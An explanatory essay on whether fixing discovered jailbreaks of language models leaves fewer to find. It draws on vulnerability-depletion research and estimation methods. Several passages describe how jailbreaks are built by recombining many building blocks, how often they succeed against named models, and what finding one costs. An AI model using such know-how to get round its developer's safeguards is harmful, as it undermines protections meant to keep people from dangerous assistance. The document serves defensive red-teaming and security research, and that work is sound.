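# Does fixing discovered jailbreaks leave fewer to find?

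## What is being fixed, and what would it mean for the supply to shrink?

A jailbreak is an input to an AI model, or a way of making such inputs, that gets the model to do what its developer trained or set it to refuse. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026) traces the term to owners of the first iPhone, released in 2007, who got round Apple's restrictions to install software it did not allow. A developer first trains a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on an enormous body of text, from which it picks up both wanted and unwanted abilities. The developer then trains it again on sample answers and on people's preferences between answers, to curb the harmful abilities. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, points out that attackers can target this later training and recover abilities that the developer tried to suppress. Someone using a jailbreak does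 this through the input alone, without altering the model itself.

Many jailbreaks work mostly on one kind of request. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on most or all of the requests a safeguard is meant to block. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, because a dangerous project usually takes several steps and a broad technique is more likely to cover all of them. Testers define "universal" differently. In a test by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, a jailbreak counted as universal only if it drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of models by the research organisation FAR.AI, requires a jailbreak to work on more than 75% of the test requests in one field, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for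 a single prompt that got all ten of its questions answered, and $10,000 for doing the same with several prompts.

Developers look for jailbreaks by red-teaming, which means making authorised attempts to break a system to find its flaws. Outsiders also report jailbreaks, sometimes through a bug bounty, a programme that pays people for reporting flaws. Software companies have run bounties for years, but jailbreaks fit them badly. TechTarget reported that OpenAI excluded jailbreaks from the bounty it opened in 2023 on the ground that model safety issues are "not individual, discrete bugs". OpenAI (2026) still excludes them from its public safety bounty and runs private campaigns on particular harms, while Anthropic takes reports of possible cybersecurity jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform for bounty programmes. If OpenAI was right in 2023, it is hard to say what it would mean for there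 to be one fewer jailbreak.

### What a developer changes after a report

A patch is any change a developer makes to fix a known flaw. In ordinary software, a vulnerability (a flaw that attackers can use) is a programming mistake, and the patch is usually corrected code. A language model has no faulty line of code to correct, so developers can instead train the model further to refuse requests it used to answer, or change the system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before the user's words. They can also leave the model unchanged and update a classifier safeguard, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks forbidden content. Restricting, suspending or banning an account stops an attacker but leaves the flaw in place.

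Anthropic used a classifier to patch a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, a model it released on June 9, 2026. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past the model's cybersecurity safeguards. The US government responded on June 12 with export controls, and Anthropic suspended access for everybody. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and restored access on July 1.

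The new classifier also blocks more of ordinary users' harmless requests during routine coding. The 99% figure covers one reported technique and doesn't indicate how many others remain. Anthropic expects more, since it considers it probably impossible to make any model fully robust. It adds in a footnote that software vulnerabilities are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. Some reports also don't lead to a fix that satisfies the person who sent them. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), an article on a Greek technology site, carries one researcher's allegation that a jailbreak of the company's chatbots still works and that its staff do not answer emails about it.

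### Six flaws or six thousand

Security researchers had the same worry about ordinary software long before chatbots. In *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?*, Bruce Schneier (2014) took up a dispute over whether the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, should tell the manufacturer about a vulnerability that nobody else seems to know about or keep it for its own attacks. Schneier thought the answer depended on how common vulnerabilities are. If they are sparse, each fix improves security, and defenders can hope to find and fix most of them. If they are plentiful, as he believed, American and Chinese searchers will mostly find different ones, so a patch does little to reduce what the other side can exploit.

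In *The Undiscovered* (2015), Dan Geer asks whether flaws are "dense or sparse". Fixing one flaw out of six removes about 17% of them (Geer says 15%). Fixing one out of six thousand removes less than 0.02%, which in his view has no detectable value and wastes the money spent on the search. In this usage, a stock of flaws (all the flaws in a system at a given time, found or not) is sparse if fixing one noticeably lowers the number left, and dense if it does not.

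The subtraction treats all flaws as interchangeable, but Schneier wrote that some are easier to find than others, and that when one person finds a vulnerability, another probably soon will or recently has. His example was Heartbleed, which went undiscovered for two years until two independent researchers found it within two days of each other. This seems to conflict with his claim that American and Chinese searchers mostly find different things. Both can be true if software contains a great many flaws and searchers keep converging on a small, easily found part of them. In that case, fixing an easy flaw helps far more than removing one flaw in six thousand would suggest, because the next attacker was likely to find that one. Schneier favoured fixing almost everything, even though he believed vulnerabilities are plentiful.

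Dan Guido (2014), in *software security, disclosure, and bug bounties*, argued that the number of bugs depends on how developers build and maintain a particular program, so software as a whole is neither sparse nor dense in bugs. OpenSSH, a widely used tool for logging in to remote computers, changes slowly, follows a settled specification and has few bugs. Browser companies compete on the speed of the component that runs JavaScript and sometimes rewrite it several times a year, so they probably introduce new bugs about as fast as they fix old ones. One more bug report does little to improve such a program, and Guido would rather spend the money on redesigning it. His point also applies to AI, where a new model can replace the old one within months, so the supply of jailbreaks can grow as well as shrink.

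None of these writers could say how many flaws a given program contained, because undiscovered flaws can't be counted directly. Geer proposed borrowing the methods biologists use to estimate the number of frogs in a pond. But those methods require it to be clear what counts as one, as it is with frogs.

### What counts as one jailbreak

Suppose a bookshop has trained its chatbot never to reveal how a detective novel ends. A customer asks for a quiz on the last chapter, with answers, and one of the answers is the murderer's name. The shop blocks that request. The next day somebody asks for a crossword about the last chapter, and the murderer's name is again one of the answers.

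The shop's patch blocked one exact wording but not the technique, which was to get the chatbot to reveal the ending inside a puzzle. Training the chatbot to refuse every puzzle about a last chapter might block the technique too. But the underlying weakness would remain, because the chatbot would still have the ending stored in it and would still refuse based on what a request looks like, not what the answer reveals. Sooner or later a customer will exploit that weakness without a puzzle. To fix it, the shop would have to remove the ending from the model or find a reliable way to stop any answer that reveals it.

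The counts at these levels differ widely. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most of them from public sources, and calculated that they can be validly combined into more than 100 million distinct variants. They adapted the published material instead of copying it because they expected AI companies to have patched the widely circulated prompts, while the mechanism behind a prompt carries over to a new version. Geer's subtraction therefore gives a different answer at each level. Blocking one variant removes less than a hundred-millionth of the pool, which is too dense at that level for a single fix to matter. Disabling one building block removes one of 67, or about 1.5%. If a single weakness lies behind all of them, the supply is as sparse as it could be at that level, and repairing the weakness would remove everything.

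Those 100 million are candidates, and most may not work on any given model. When the team tried 1,500 of them, none was a universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On Grok 4.5, from SpaceX's AI division, 63 of the 1,000 variants drawn at random were universal jailbreaks, as were 385 of the 500 that an experienced red-teamer had put together by hand, for a total of 448. But every variant tested came from one of only 23 core strategies. The random and hand-made variants also tended to succeed against the same models in the same fields, from which Timm and colleagues concluded that the expert was exploiting the same weaknesses more effectively. Grok 4.5 therefore seems to have far fewer than 448 separate flaws, although nobody has established what should count as one flaw.

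*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which treats attacks on language models as a form of malware, makes a similar distinction between individual jailbreaks, which stop working as companies update their models and filters, and the underlying vulnerability, which persists. A sufficiently hostile input can still get past safety training. Whether this vulnerability is one weakness or many depends on what causes jailbreaks.

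The count also depends on severity. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and calls a jailbreak "minor" if it unlocks only those requests. By the end of June 2026 Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 and expected many minor ones, so the model's total was either zero or large depending on how severe a jailbreak had to be to count. Whether something is a jailbreak at all can also be disputed. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker announced a jailbreak shortly after the launch and that the company replied it was not a real one.

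### Fewer flaws, costlier flaws, less harm

People who say that patching makes a system safer may mean that fewer flaws exist, that the next flaw is harder to find, or that attackers do less harm. The older writers on software differ on which of these they consider. Rescorla (2004), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, judged the search for vulnerabilities by harm, asking whether it reduces the number of intrusions. Schneier asked whether a patch makes it harder for criminals to find the next flaw, and Geer's arithmetic concerns how many flaws are left.

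The number of flaws and the effort needed to find one can change independently. A developer who removes the dozen easiest jailbreaks out of many thousands barely reduces the number, but may increase the time needed to find one from an afternoon to a month. Better searchers or tools can also make jailbreaks easier to find even if the number of flaws stays the same or shrinks. In the Grok 4.5 tests, the model and its flaws stayed the same, but the share of variants that worked rose from about 6% to 77% when a skilled person chose them. Timm and colleagues put the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they note that these estimates are for an attacker who has their software. The estimates are good evidence that Gemini 3.1 Pro is harder to break by this method, but much weaker evidence about how many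 flaws either model contains.

Harm also depends on how use of the model is monitored and on what attackers can get elsewhere. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes a strategy of making jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive, and of monitoring use to detect successful attacks and shut them down. Monitoring can prevent harm without removing any flaws. When Anthropic reviewed the Amazon report, every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability. If that is right (and the company had an interest in saying so), the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new, and patching it cannot have prevented much harm. Even a patch that blocks something valuable may only send attackers to a competitor's model with weaker safeguards.

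Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity scores what an attacker gains separately from how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. In one hypothetical example, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a real software vulnerability. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool is assumed to have been able to find the vulnerability. The same jailbreak with the same output scores zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

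Different kinds of evidence about patching therefore support different claims. If searchers' effort and skill stay the same, a falling rate of discovery suggests that fewer flaws exist. Hours or dollars per jailbreak measure how hard or expensive it is for a particular kind of searcher, with particular tools, to find one. Only records of what attackers went on to do can show that harm has fallen, and developers publish far less about those actions than about how many attacks their classifiers block.

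## How can anyone measure flaws that nobody has found?

The flaws that people have already found give some evidence of how many remain. A falling rate of discovery suggests that fewer are left, provided that searchers keep working equally hard. If two people search separately and find the same flaws, there are probably not many others. Biologists, codebreakers and software engineers have developed formulas based on these two kinds of evidence. Most of the formulas work well when all flaws are equally easy to find, but they can be badly wrong when some are harder to find than others.

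### Discovery curves

The simplest method is to graph how many new flaws are found each month. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, Rescorla compares two models of such a graph. In one, searchers find new flaws at a constant average rate, say ten a month in both the first year and the tenth. Fixing flaws then has no visible effect on the supply, which is effectively infinite.

The other, the Goel-Okumoto model, starts from a finite stock. Call the number of flaws at release N, and let b be the rate at which searchers find each flaw that is left. If b is 0.1 a month, they find about a tenth of the remaining flaws every month. After t months N·e^(-bt) flaws remain, where e is about 2.718, and multiplying by b gives the number of finds per month:

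rate = N·b·e^(-bt)

With N = 100 and b = 0.1, searchers find ten flaws a month at first and three a month by the end of the first year. A researcher with only the monthly counts can estimate b from how fast they fall, then divide the starting rate by b to get N. A rate that starts at ten a month and halves every seven months implies 100 flaws. If it takes seven years to halve, the same starting rate implies about 1,200. In noisy counts, such a slow decline is hard to distinguish from no decline, and Rescorla's data were consistent with both.

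The value of b depends on the searchers as well as the flaws. Suppose a company removes half the flaws in a program while the number of people searching it doubles. The number of flaws found each month stays the same, so patching appears to have achieved nothing. If people instead lose interest in an ageing program, the count falls even if just as many flaws remain. Rescorla could not correct for changes in search effort because the only available measure of effort was the number of vulnerabilities found, which he was trying to explain.

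The remedy is to plot finds against hours of work, tests or dollars instead of months. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), a study of AI agents' willingness to help with illicit tasks, does this for jailbreaks. It applies survival analysis, the statistics of how long patients live, to the number of attack strategies a tester tries before one works on a given request. The resulting curve shows how quickly a red team succeeds. But each request drops out of the analysis after the first success, so the curve doesn't estimate how many other jailbreaks would have worked.

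### Frogs in a pond

Removal sampling needs only two points on the curve. In Geer's example, somebody hunts frogs for a fixed time and removes 78. A week later, a hunt of the same length yields 57. The catch has fallen by 27%, so the first hunt presumably removed about 27% of the frogs, which means the pond started with about 290. The estimated starting population is N = n1²/(n1 − n2), where n1 and n2 are the two catches.

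Patching a flaw is like permanently removing a frog from the pond. Geer therefore suggested treating a program's patch history as one long removal experiment, in which a steady rate of patches might mean that flaws are too dense for patching to deplete. He added that one patch may fix several flaws, which makes the count less accurate. The removal method is weak because it relies on the difference between two noisy numbers. If the second hunt had caught 70 frogs instead of 57, the estimate would have been about 760. A second catch of 78 or more would have given no estimate at all, because the catch would not have fallen.

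In capture-recapture, the hunter marks the frogs and puts them back. Geer's hunter bands 41 frogs and a week later catches 62, six of them banded. About a tenth of the second catch has bands, so the 41 banded frogs should be about a tenth of all the frogs in the pond. The formula N = n1·n2/m, where n1 and n2 are the sizes of the two catches and m is the number of animals caught both times, gives 424 frogs. Geer recommends a small-sample correction that lowers the estimate to 377.

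Two people searching the same program can replace the two hunts. Suppose one finds 40 flaws, the other finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The second searcher found 12 of the first one's 40, or 30%. If she also found 30% of all the flaws, her 30 imply a total of 100. If the lists shared only one flaw, the estimate would be 1,200, and if they shared two, it would be 600, so one more shared flaw can halve the estimate. A very small overlap is therefore decent evidence that there are many flaws, but poor evidence of how many.

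The method also requires the two searches to be independent. People who have read the same blog posts tend to find the same flaws, which makes the estimate too low. If a searcher avoids flaws that others have reported, perhaps because a bounty pays only for new ones, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high. The same happens if a developer patches what the first searcher found before the second starts. Geer proposed hiring three or more independent teams to test the same program. Engineers had used capture-recapture on ordinary design faults since at least 1993, but in 2015 he knew of nobody who had used it on undiscovered vulnerabilities.

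### The chance that the next find is new

The Good-Turing estimate instead gives the chance that the next find will be new, which is about the share of finds seen exactly once. I. J. Good published it in 1953, after working with Alan Turing on codebreaking at Bletchley Park, as *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts.

Suppose a company receives 50 reports that describe 20 different jailbreaks, and 10 of those jailbreaks appear in only one report each. The chance that the next report describes something new is about 10 out of 50, or 20%. (Dividing by the 20 jailbreaks instead of the 50 reports would wrongly give 50%.) This works because any of the 50 reports could have arrived last. The last report describes something new only if no other report describes the same jailbreak, and that is true of 10 of the 50.

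Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied this method to software by treating testing as the discovery of species. He studied fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program automatically generated inputs to see whether any make it crash. His "species" were the paths that inputs take through the program's code. In one run on an image-processing library, the tool had tried 63.6 million inputs after 12 hours, and 447 paths had come up exactly once. That gave the next input an estimated chance of about seven in a million of taking a new path, so finding one should have taken about a minute and a half. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had come up exactly once, and the expected wait had risen to 15 minutes. None of the inputs had crashed the program, so Böhme could also use the estimated chance of a new path as an upper limit on the chance that the next input would cause a crash.

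Böhme also estimated the total number of paths with a related formula, Chao1. It squares the number of paths seen exactly once, divides by twice the number seen exactly twice, and adds the result to the number already found. After 24 hours this gave roughly 5,200 paths, of which the tool appeared to have found 98%. By the end of the week the tool had found 5,392, more than the estimated total, so the true share at 24 hours was closer to 94%. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which uses Good-Turing to look for little-tested conditions in machine-learning systems, describes Chao's estimator as a lower bound.

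Forecasts of future finds have limits too. According to *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026), a standard method for predicting new species can become unstable when the forecast extends beyond double the original sample. Forecasts can also be too low when searchers learn as they go. Ten minutes into one of Böhme's runs, the tool was forecast to have executed 71.7% of the program's statements by minute 15. It reached 83.3% because it builds new inputs from earlier ones that reached new code. Human red-teamers learn as well, so a forecast based on their first week could also be too low.

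All these estimates hold only for the searcher who produced the data. Böhme's apply to inputs that his tool could generate, and an attacker with another tool may easily reach paths that his almost never did. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply the same formula to ordinary users, because ten defects behind an obscure menu threaten fewer people than one on the sign-in screen. The formula requires a record of every encounter with a defect. A list with one entry per bug won't work, because every bug appears exactly once and the formula would then give a 100% chance that the next find is new. Their estimate, which they call a conservative upper bound, is conservative only on average. In their simulation of 20 equally common bugs and 25 encounters, it matched or exceeded the true value 53% of the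 time.

A search that finds nothing may be even less informative. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a test of 520 prompts in which a model never gives a harmful answer. This result is 0.77 times as likely if the model gives harmful answers to one prompt in 1,000 as it is if the rate is one in 2,000, so it barely helps to tell the two rates apart. The test works much better for more common harms, since 458 prompts with no harmful answer are ten times as likely at a rate of one in 200 as at one in 100.

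### Twenty easy flaws and ten thousand hard ones

Some real flaws are easier to find than others. For example, a system might have 20 easy flaws and 10,000 hard ones. In a month, a searcher might have a 0.3 chance of finding each easy flaw and a 0.0001 chance of finding each hard one.

| | Easy | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws in the system | 20 | 10,000 | 10,020 |
| Average finds by one searcher in a month | 6 | 1 | 7 |
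| Average finds that two searchers share | 1.8 | 0.0001 | 1.8 |

Capture-recapture gives an estimate of 7 × 7 / 1.8, or about 27 flaws, when there are actually 10,020. Nearly all the overlap comes from the easy flaws, so the estimate is roughly the number of easy flaws and leaves out almost all the others.

Removal sampling gives the same wrong answer. If the developer fixes the first month's seven finds, 14 easy flaws remain, and the searcher finds 4.2 of them in the second month along with one more hard flaw. The catch has fallen from 7 to 5.2, which again implies a total of about 27. A Goel-Okumoto curve fitted to those two months also gives 27. The agreement between the three methods is not strong confirmation, because all three estimates depend mostly on the same 20 easy flaws. A longer record would reveal the problem, since the searcher would be down to about 1.1 finds a month by the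 end of the first year, and the rate would then stay close to one for decades instead of falling to zero.

Good-Turing does better because it estimates the chance that the next find is new, rather than the total number of flaws. Suppose ten searchers each spend a month on the system and the developer patches nothing. On average they make 70 finds, covering about 29 different flaws, about 12.4 of which turn up only once. The estimated chance that the next find is new is therefore 12.4/70, or 18%, and the true figure is 17%. The remaining 82% is the estimated chance that the next find repeats a known flaw, not the share of flaws found, which is only 0.3%. Chao1 gives about 46 flaws, which is correct as a lower bound but doesn't help decide whether flaws are sparse or dense.

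Many duplicate reports do not prove that few jailbreaks are left to find, because a bounty programme could receive the same few over and over while thousands of others remain undiscovered.

Now suppose the developer fixes all 20 easy flaws. The stock falls by only 0.2%, from 10,020 to 10,000, so by Geer's arithmetic the fixes are almost worthless. But the searcher now finds one flaw a month instead of seven, so an attacker who used to need about four days to find one needs a month. Patching is still useful when the stock is large, as long as it removes the flaws that attackers would have found first.

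That gain comes only once, because after the easy flaws are gone, fixing one more removes a ten-thousandth of what is left and makes no noticeable difference to the next searcher. A better tool could also erase the gain. If it raised the chance of finding each hard flaw from 0.0001 to 0.001 a month, the searcher would find ten a month, more than before the developer fixed anything.

The two groups are invented, but there is good evidence that some flaws in real software are much easier to find than others. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, analysed more than four years of computing time on almost 300 programs. With twice as many machines, their tools found the same flaws in half the time, but finding each additional flaw within a fixed time required exponentially more machines. In their illustration, a company fixes everything that 2.5 million machines can find in a month. An attacker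 who runs the same tools on five million machines would have at most about a 15% chance of finding a critical bug that the company missed.

Jailbreaks seem to be uneven too. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, from Microsoft, models an attacker who makes many attempts at each of a set of forbidden requests. If every request were equally easy to break, the share not yet broken would fall exponentially, like the number of remaining bugs in the Goel-Okumoto model. The paper instead lets the chance of success vary between requests, and the share then falls as a power of the number of attempts. With a power of one half, for example, four times as many attempts only halve the share that is left. This variation is between requests, and the variation between jailbreaks could be wider or narrower.

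One could try to correct the estimate by sorting flaws by difficulty and estimating each group separately. Geer takes this advice from Scott Vander Wiel and Lawrence Votta, who simulated design reviews at Bell Labs. They added that more than one reviewer must find some of the same faults in each group. In the example, two searchers would each have to work for about 100 months before they could expect to have even one hard flaw in common, so the method fails for exactly the flaws that the original estimate missed.

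Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, doubts that there is a meaningful total to estimate. He argues from Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computing which implies that no general procedure can decide whether any given program has a particular kind of behaviour. He concludes that nobody can ever list all the vulnerabilities in modern software and that the supply is essentially unlimited. The theorem doesn't show that any particular program has many flaws, so his conclusion seems too strong. Even if Spring is right, a developer can still measure how long a given searcher takes to find the next flaw, which is what patching changed in the two-group example.

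### What jailbreak data would need to record

Nobody appears to have published a capture-recapture estimate for jailbreaks. Making one would require at least two teams to attack the same version of a model without sharing results, and the developer to hold back patches until every team had finished. The teams would also need separate sources of ideas, because their findings would overlap if they started from the same public collection of jailbreaks. A Good-Turing estimate would require the developer to keep every duplicate report and to say whose behaviour the reports represent, since paid red-teamers and criminals may look in different places.

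Discovery curves and removal sampling need a record of effort, which developers often have to reconstruct afterwards. During an invitation-only bug bounty on its classifiers, Anthropic received 113 jailbreak reports through HackerOne but had no direct record of the hours participants spent. It estimated those hours by dividing participants' activity into blocks of time and counting the blocks in which they sent queries. It chose the block length that best matched the hours some participants reported in a survey, but warns that people may have overstated their hours. The effort behind automated attacks is easier to track. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which collects jailbreak tactics from real users' conversations and recombines them, reports the average number of queries needed to find each additional distinct attack.

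Even a complete log of attempts is hard to interpret if nobody has defined which attacks it samples. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that an attack success rate estimates how often some population of attacks succeeds, and that comparing two rates makes sense only if the populations and definitions of success are suitable for the comparison. A fall in the rate from 10% to 5% could mean that a patch worked or that the second red team chose weaker attacks.

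The hardest requirement is an agreed rule for when two jailbreaks are the same. WildTeaming compares the wording of successful attacks and counts clusters of tactics. Timm and colleagues look at which building blocks two jailbreaks share, ignoring any that are common to all the candidates. Two equally successful jailbreaks that share half of their remaining blocks count as about 1.3 jailbreaks instead of two.

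As with Geer's subtraction, the choice of rule for grouping items can decide the result. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which applies Good-Turing and Chao1 to models' outputs, notes that a rule based on wording counts paraphrases as separate items. More items then appear exactly once, and the estimated chance of finding something new rises. A coarser rule lowers that estimate, and a red team soon seems to have found everything.

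Some researchers have used related methods on AI systems. *ASPIRE* (2026), an automated red-teaming system for AI agents, uses a diversity index from ecology, the probability that two randomly chosen finds belong to different categories. If 90% of finds fall into one category and 10% into another, the index is 0.18, which suggests that one easy kind of flaw dominates. The index gives rare categories little weight, so it is a poor guide to what the search has missed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from small tests to the much larger number of queries a model receives in use. It could, for example, forecast whether any of 100,000 jailbreak attempts of a certain kind will succeed, but it doesn't count distinct flaws.

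The closest thing to a Good-Turing study of jailbreaks is *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026), which studies accidental failures. It estimates the chance that an AI agent's next session will contain a kind of failure testers have not yet seen. Ordinary confidence limits become unreliable if a developer keeps checking them and stops testing when the number looks good, so Li, Hays and colleagues built one that stays valid however often the developer checks. They tried it on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, after a language model had helped sort the failures into 538 kinds. It took about 3,000 sessions on average to certify that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%.

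Their method allows testers to count a failure as new only if the fixes already in place would not prevent it. This rule would suit patching well, because the estimate would then measure what the patches leave uncovered. But the method treats trivial and disastrous failures alike, and it requires the test sessions to resemble later use or to differ from it in a known way. Attackers choose their inputs to get past the current defences, and no developer knows in advance how those inputs will differ from the ones it tested.

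## Does patching use up the flaws in ordinary software?

Nobody has a long record of jailbreak discoveries, but such records exist for software flaws. Since 2004 several teams have used them to test whether patching leaves fewer flaws to find. Their results differ, partly because some teams studied a fixed body of code and others studied products that kept changing.

### Four operating systems and no clear decline

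For *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, Rescorla took his data from ICAT, an index of known vulnerabilities that NIST ran. He needed to know how old each flaw was at discovery, because programs come out at different times and a monthly count of discoveries would mix many programs' discovery curves. ICAT did not record when a flaw entered the code, so he used the release date of the earliest affected version. That gave him 1,391 flaws with an approximate age.

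Rescorla counted the flaws found each quarter in one release each of Windows NT, Solaris, FreeBSD and Red Hat Linux, and found no statistically reliable decline in any of them. When he grouped flaws by the year they entered the code, from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline.

Pooling all 1,391 flaws did produce a decline, with a half-life of about 2.5 years, the time searchers took to find half the flaws. Rescorla treated this as the best case for patching, because pooling exaggerates the decline. His records covered 1997 to 2002, so a program released in 2000 could not contribute a five-year-old flaw, which made old flaws look rarer than they were. The decline was slightly slower when he kept only the high-severity flaws.

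He concluded that he could not rule out a constant rate of discovery, which is weaker than showing that the rate was constant. He estimated a downward trend in three of the four operating systems and in all four yearly groups, but the estimates were usually too uncertain to distinguish from no trend. He had only 39 flaws for FreeBSD and 51 for Red Hat, over about three years each, and a slow decline would be hard to see in so little data. The results for Windows NT and Solaris are more informative because he had over 100 flaws and about seven years of records for each.

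### The same question in OpenBSD

In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), Ozment objected to the data. ICAT's discovery dates could be wrong by several months, and it left out many flaws from before September 1999. People who report a flaw often test only the current version, which makes the flaw look newer than it is. Ozment acknowledged that this last error biases the data towards showing depletion, so correcting it could have strengthened Rescorla's case.

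Ozment studied OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers make security their main selling point. They publish every change to the source code, so he could trace each flaw to the date its faulty lines were written. He counted 39 flaws that were already in version 2.2 and were discovered in the 30 months after its release in December 1997. He fitted ten models to the monthly counts, and two fitted acceptably. One implied that about 11 flaws were left and the other about 4, with a 95% range from 0 to 18.

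Two acceptable fits out of ten are not strong evidence, because trying many models raises the chance that one will fit by luck. Ozment also credited Rescorla with pointing out that a model without depletion might fit the same data.

The forecasts soon failed. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter followed OpenBSD for seven and a half years and fifteen versions, starting from version 2.3 in May 1998. They counted 60 flaws in the original code that were discovered after the release of version 2.7 in mid-2000, about when Ozment's earlier data ended. His models had predicted only 4 or 11 more. The two studies used different databases and starting versions, but that can hardly explain so large a gap. Ozment later added a note to the 2005 paper telling readers to use the newer analysis, in which depletion starts later and proceeds more slowly.

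The newer study did find depletion, though. Of the 140 flaws reported during the study period, 87 (62%) were in the code from the start. Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half to 28 in the second, and the 95% ranges around the two numbers do not overlap. The median lifetime of the original flaws was at least 2.6 years, and possibly longer because the calculation leaves out flaws that nobody had found yet.

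The decline became statistically significant only by the end of the sixth year. A three-year study could easily have missed it, which may explain why Rescorla found no decline in FreeBSD and Red Hat. Study length doesn't explain the Windows NT and Solaris results, but the choice of code might. Rescorla followed particular releases, which people gradually stop using. Ozment and Schechter followed old code that was still part of a current product, so people searching for flaws had more reason to keep looking at it. In the last version they studied, 61% of the lines had not changed since the first.

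Ozment and Schechter had no measure of how many people were searching or how skilled they were, so some of the decline could be due to less effort. They also counted some bundles of fixes as a single flaw, which they warn may make depletion look faster. They chose OpenBSD because its developers cared about security, so a less careful project might have shown no decline.

They estimated that searchers had found 67.6% of the original flaws, which would leave about 42. This estimate is less certain than the decline itself. Only one of their seven models fitted acceptably, and in its standard form that model (Musa's logarithmic model) has no final total, because discoveries slow down but never stop. Extending its curve by seven and a half years gives about 50 more finds, which is more than the 42 supposedly left. We would expect a curve of this shape if searchers find the easy flaws first and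 many hard ones remain.

### What new code adds

Developers kept adding code to OpenBSD while people searched the old code for flaws. The table regroups Ozment and Schechter's counts by the version that was current when each flaw was reported or fixed. It leaves out the middle version, 3.0, so that each column covers seven versions.

| Flaws found in OpenBSD | Versions 2.3 to 2.9 | Versions 3.1 to 3.7 |
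|---|---|---|
| In the original code | 55 | 29 |
| In code added later | 18 | 31 |
| Total | 73 | 60 |

The number of flaws found in the original code fell by 26, or almost half, but the number found in newer code rose by 13, so the total fell by less than a fifth. Someone looking only at the totals could reasonably have thought patching was achieving little.

Suppose that each year developers add 20 flaws to a program, and searchers find and fix a tenth of the flaws present. If the program starts with 500 flaws, it loses 50 in the first year and gains 20. The decline slows as the number of flaws falls, and it stops at 200, where fixes and additions balance. From then on searchers find 20 flaws a year, just as they would if the supply were inexhaustible. But without patching, the number of flaws would grow by 20 a year, so a flat discovery rate in a changing product doesn't show that patching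 is useless.

Some of the new flaws come from the patches themselves. Ozment estimated, using one of two models, that every hundred fixes introduced about 15 new flaws. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, a large study of how flaws arise and disappear, found that creating a flaw takes at least four changes to the code on average. Developers often make those changes during maintenance, so a product can gain flaws even without new features.

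Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years, from 1998 to 2020, and added nine years of the Firefox browser. They collected 263 flaws in OpenBSD and 1,630 in Firefox. In both programs, the number of known flaws per million lines of code generally fell from one release to the next, but in newly added code it fluctuated without steadily improving. They concluded that both products become more secure with time, but that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code.

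Part of the fall comes from the method. A flaw counts towards a release only if somebody had found it by 2020, and searchers had 22 years to find the flaws in the OpenBSD of 1998 but very little time to search the newest version. Shi and colleagues concede that the last few releases may contain more flaws than they counted. The undercount probably affects earlier releases too, because a tenth of the OpenBSD flaws they studied lasted more than seven years.

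Discoveries per year are less open to this objection. Of the 263 OpenBSD flaws, 114 were found after the period that Ozment and Schechter had studied. That is about 20 a year in the first seven and a half years and about 8 a year in the next fourteen and a half. Because these figures include flaws in new code, they are decent evidence that people now find fewer flaws in OpenBSD as a whole. They are not decent evidence that it contains fewer flaws, since fewer people may have been looking.

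Robert Graham tried to settle the dispute in a 2016 post on the blog Errata Security by distinguishing individual programs from software as a whole. He argued that vulnerabilities are sparse, so researchers can make one important program, such as Chrome or the encryption library OpenSSL, much safer by searching it intensively and patching what they find. But the world contains so much code, and it changes so fast, that developers add flaws faster than anyone fixes them. Fixing a bug in a random internet-connected gadget therefore barely affects the total number of flaws.

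Graham cited prices as evidence of progress. He wrote that hackers could earn $1 million for a way to break into an iPhone, whereas 15 years earlier Windows flaws were so easy to get that the National Security Agency did not pay for them. But prices depend on buyers' budgets and how badly they want to get in, as well as on how hard the flaws are to find.

The OpenBSD record fits his view fairly well. Chrome is a harder case because Guido thought browsers gained bugs about as fast as developers removed them. Graham may be right that breaking into Chrome has become harder, but that doesn't show that the number of flaws in it is falling.

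### Old flaws in Chromium and Linux

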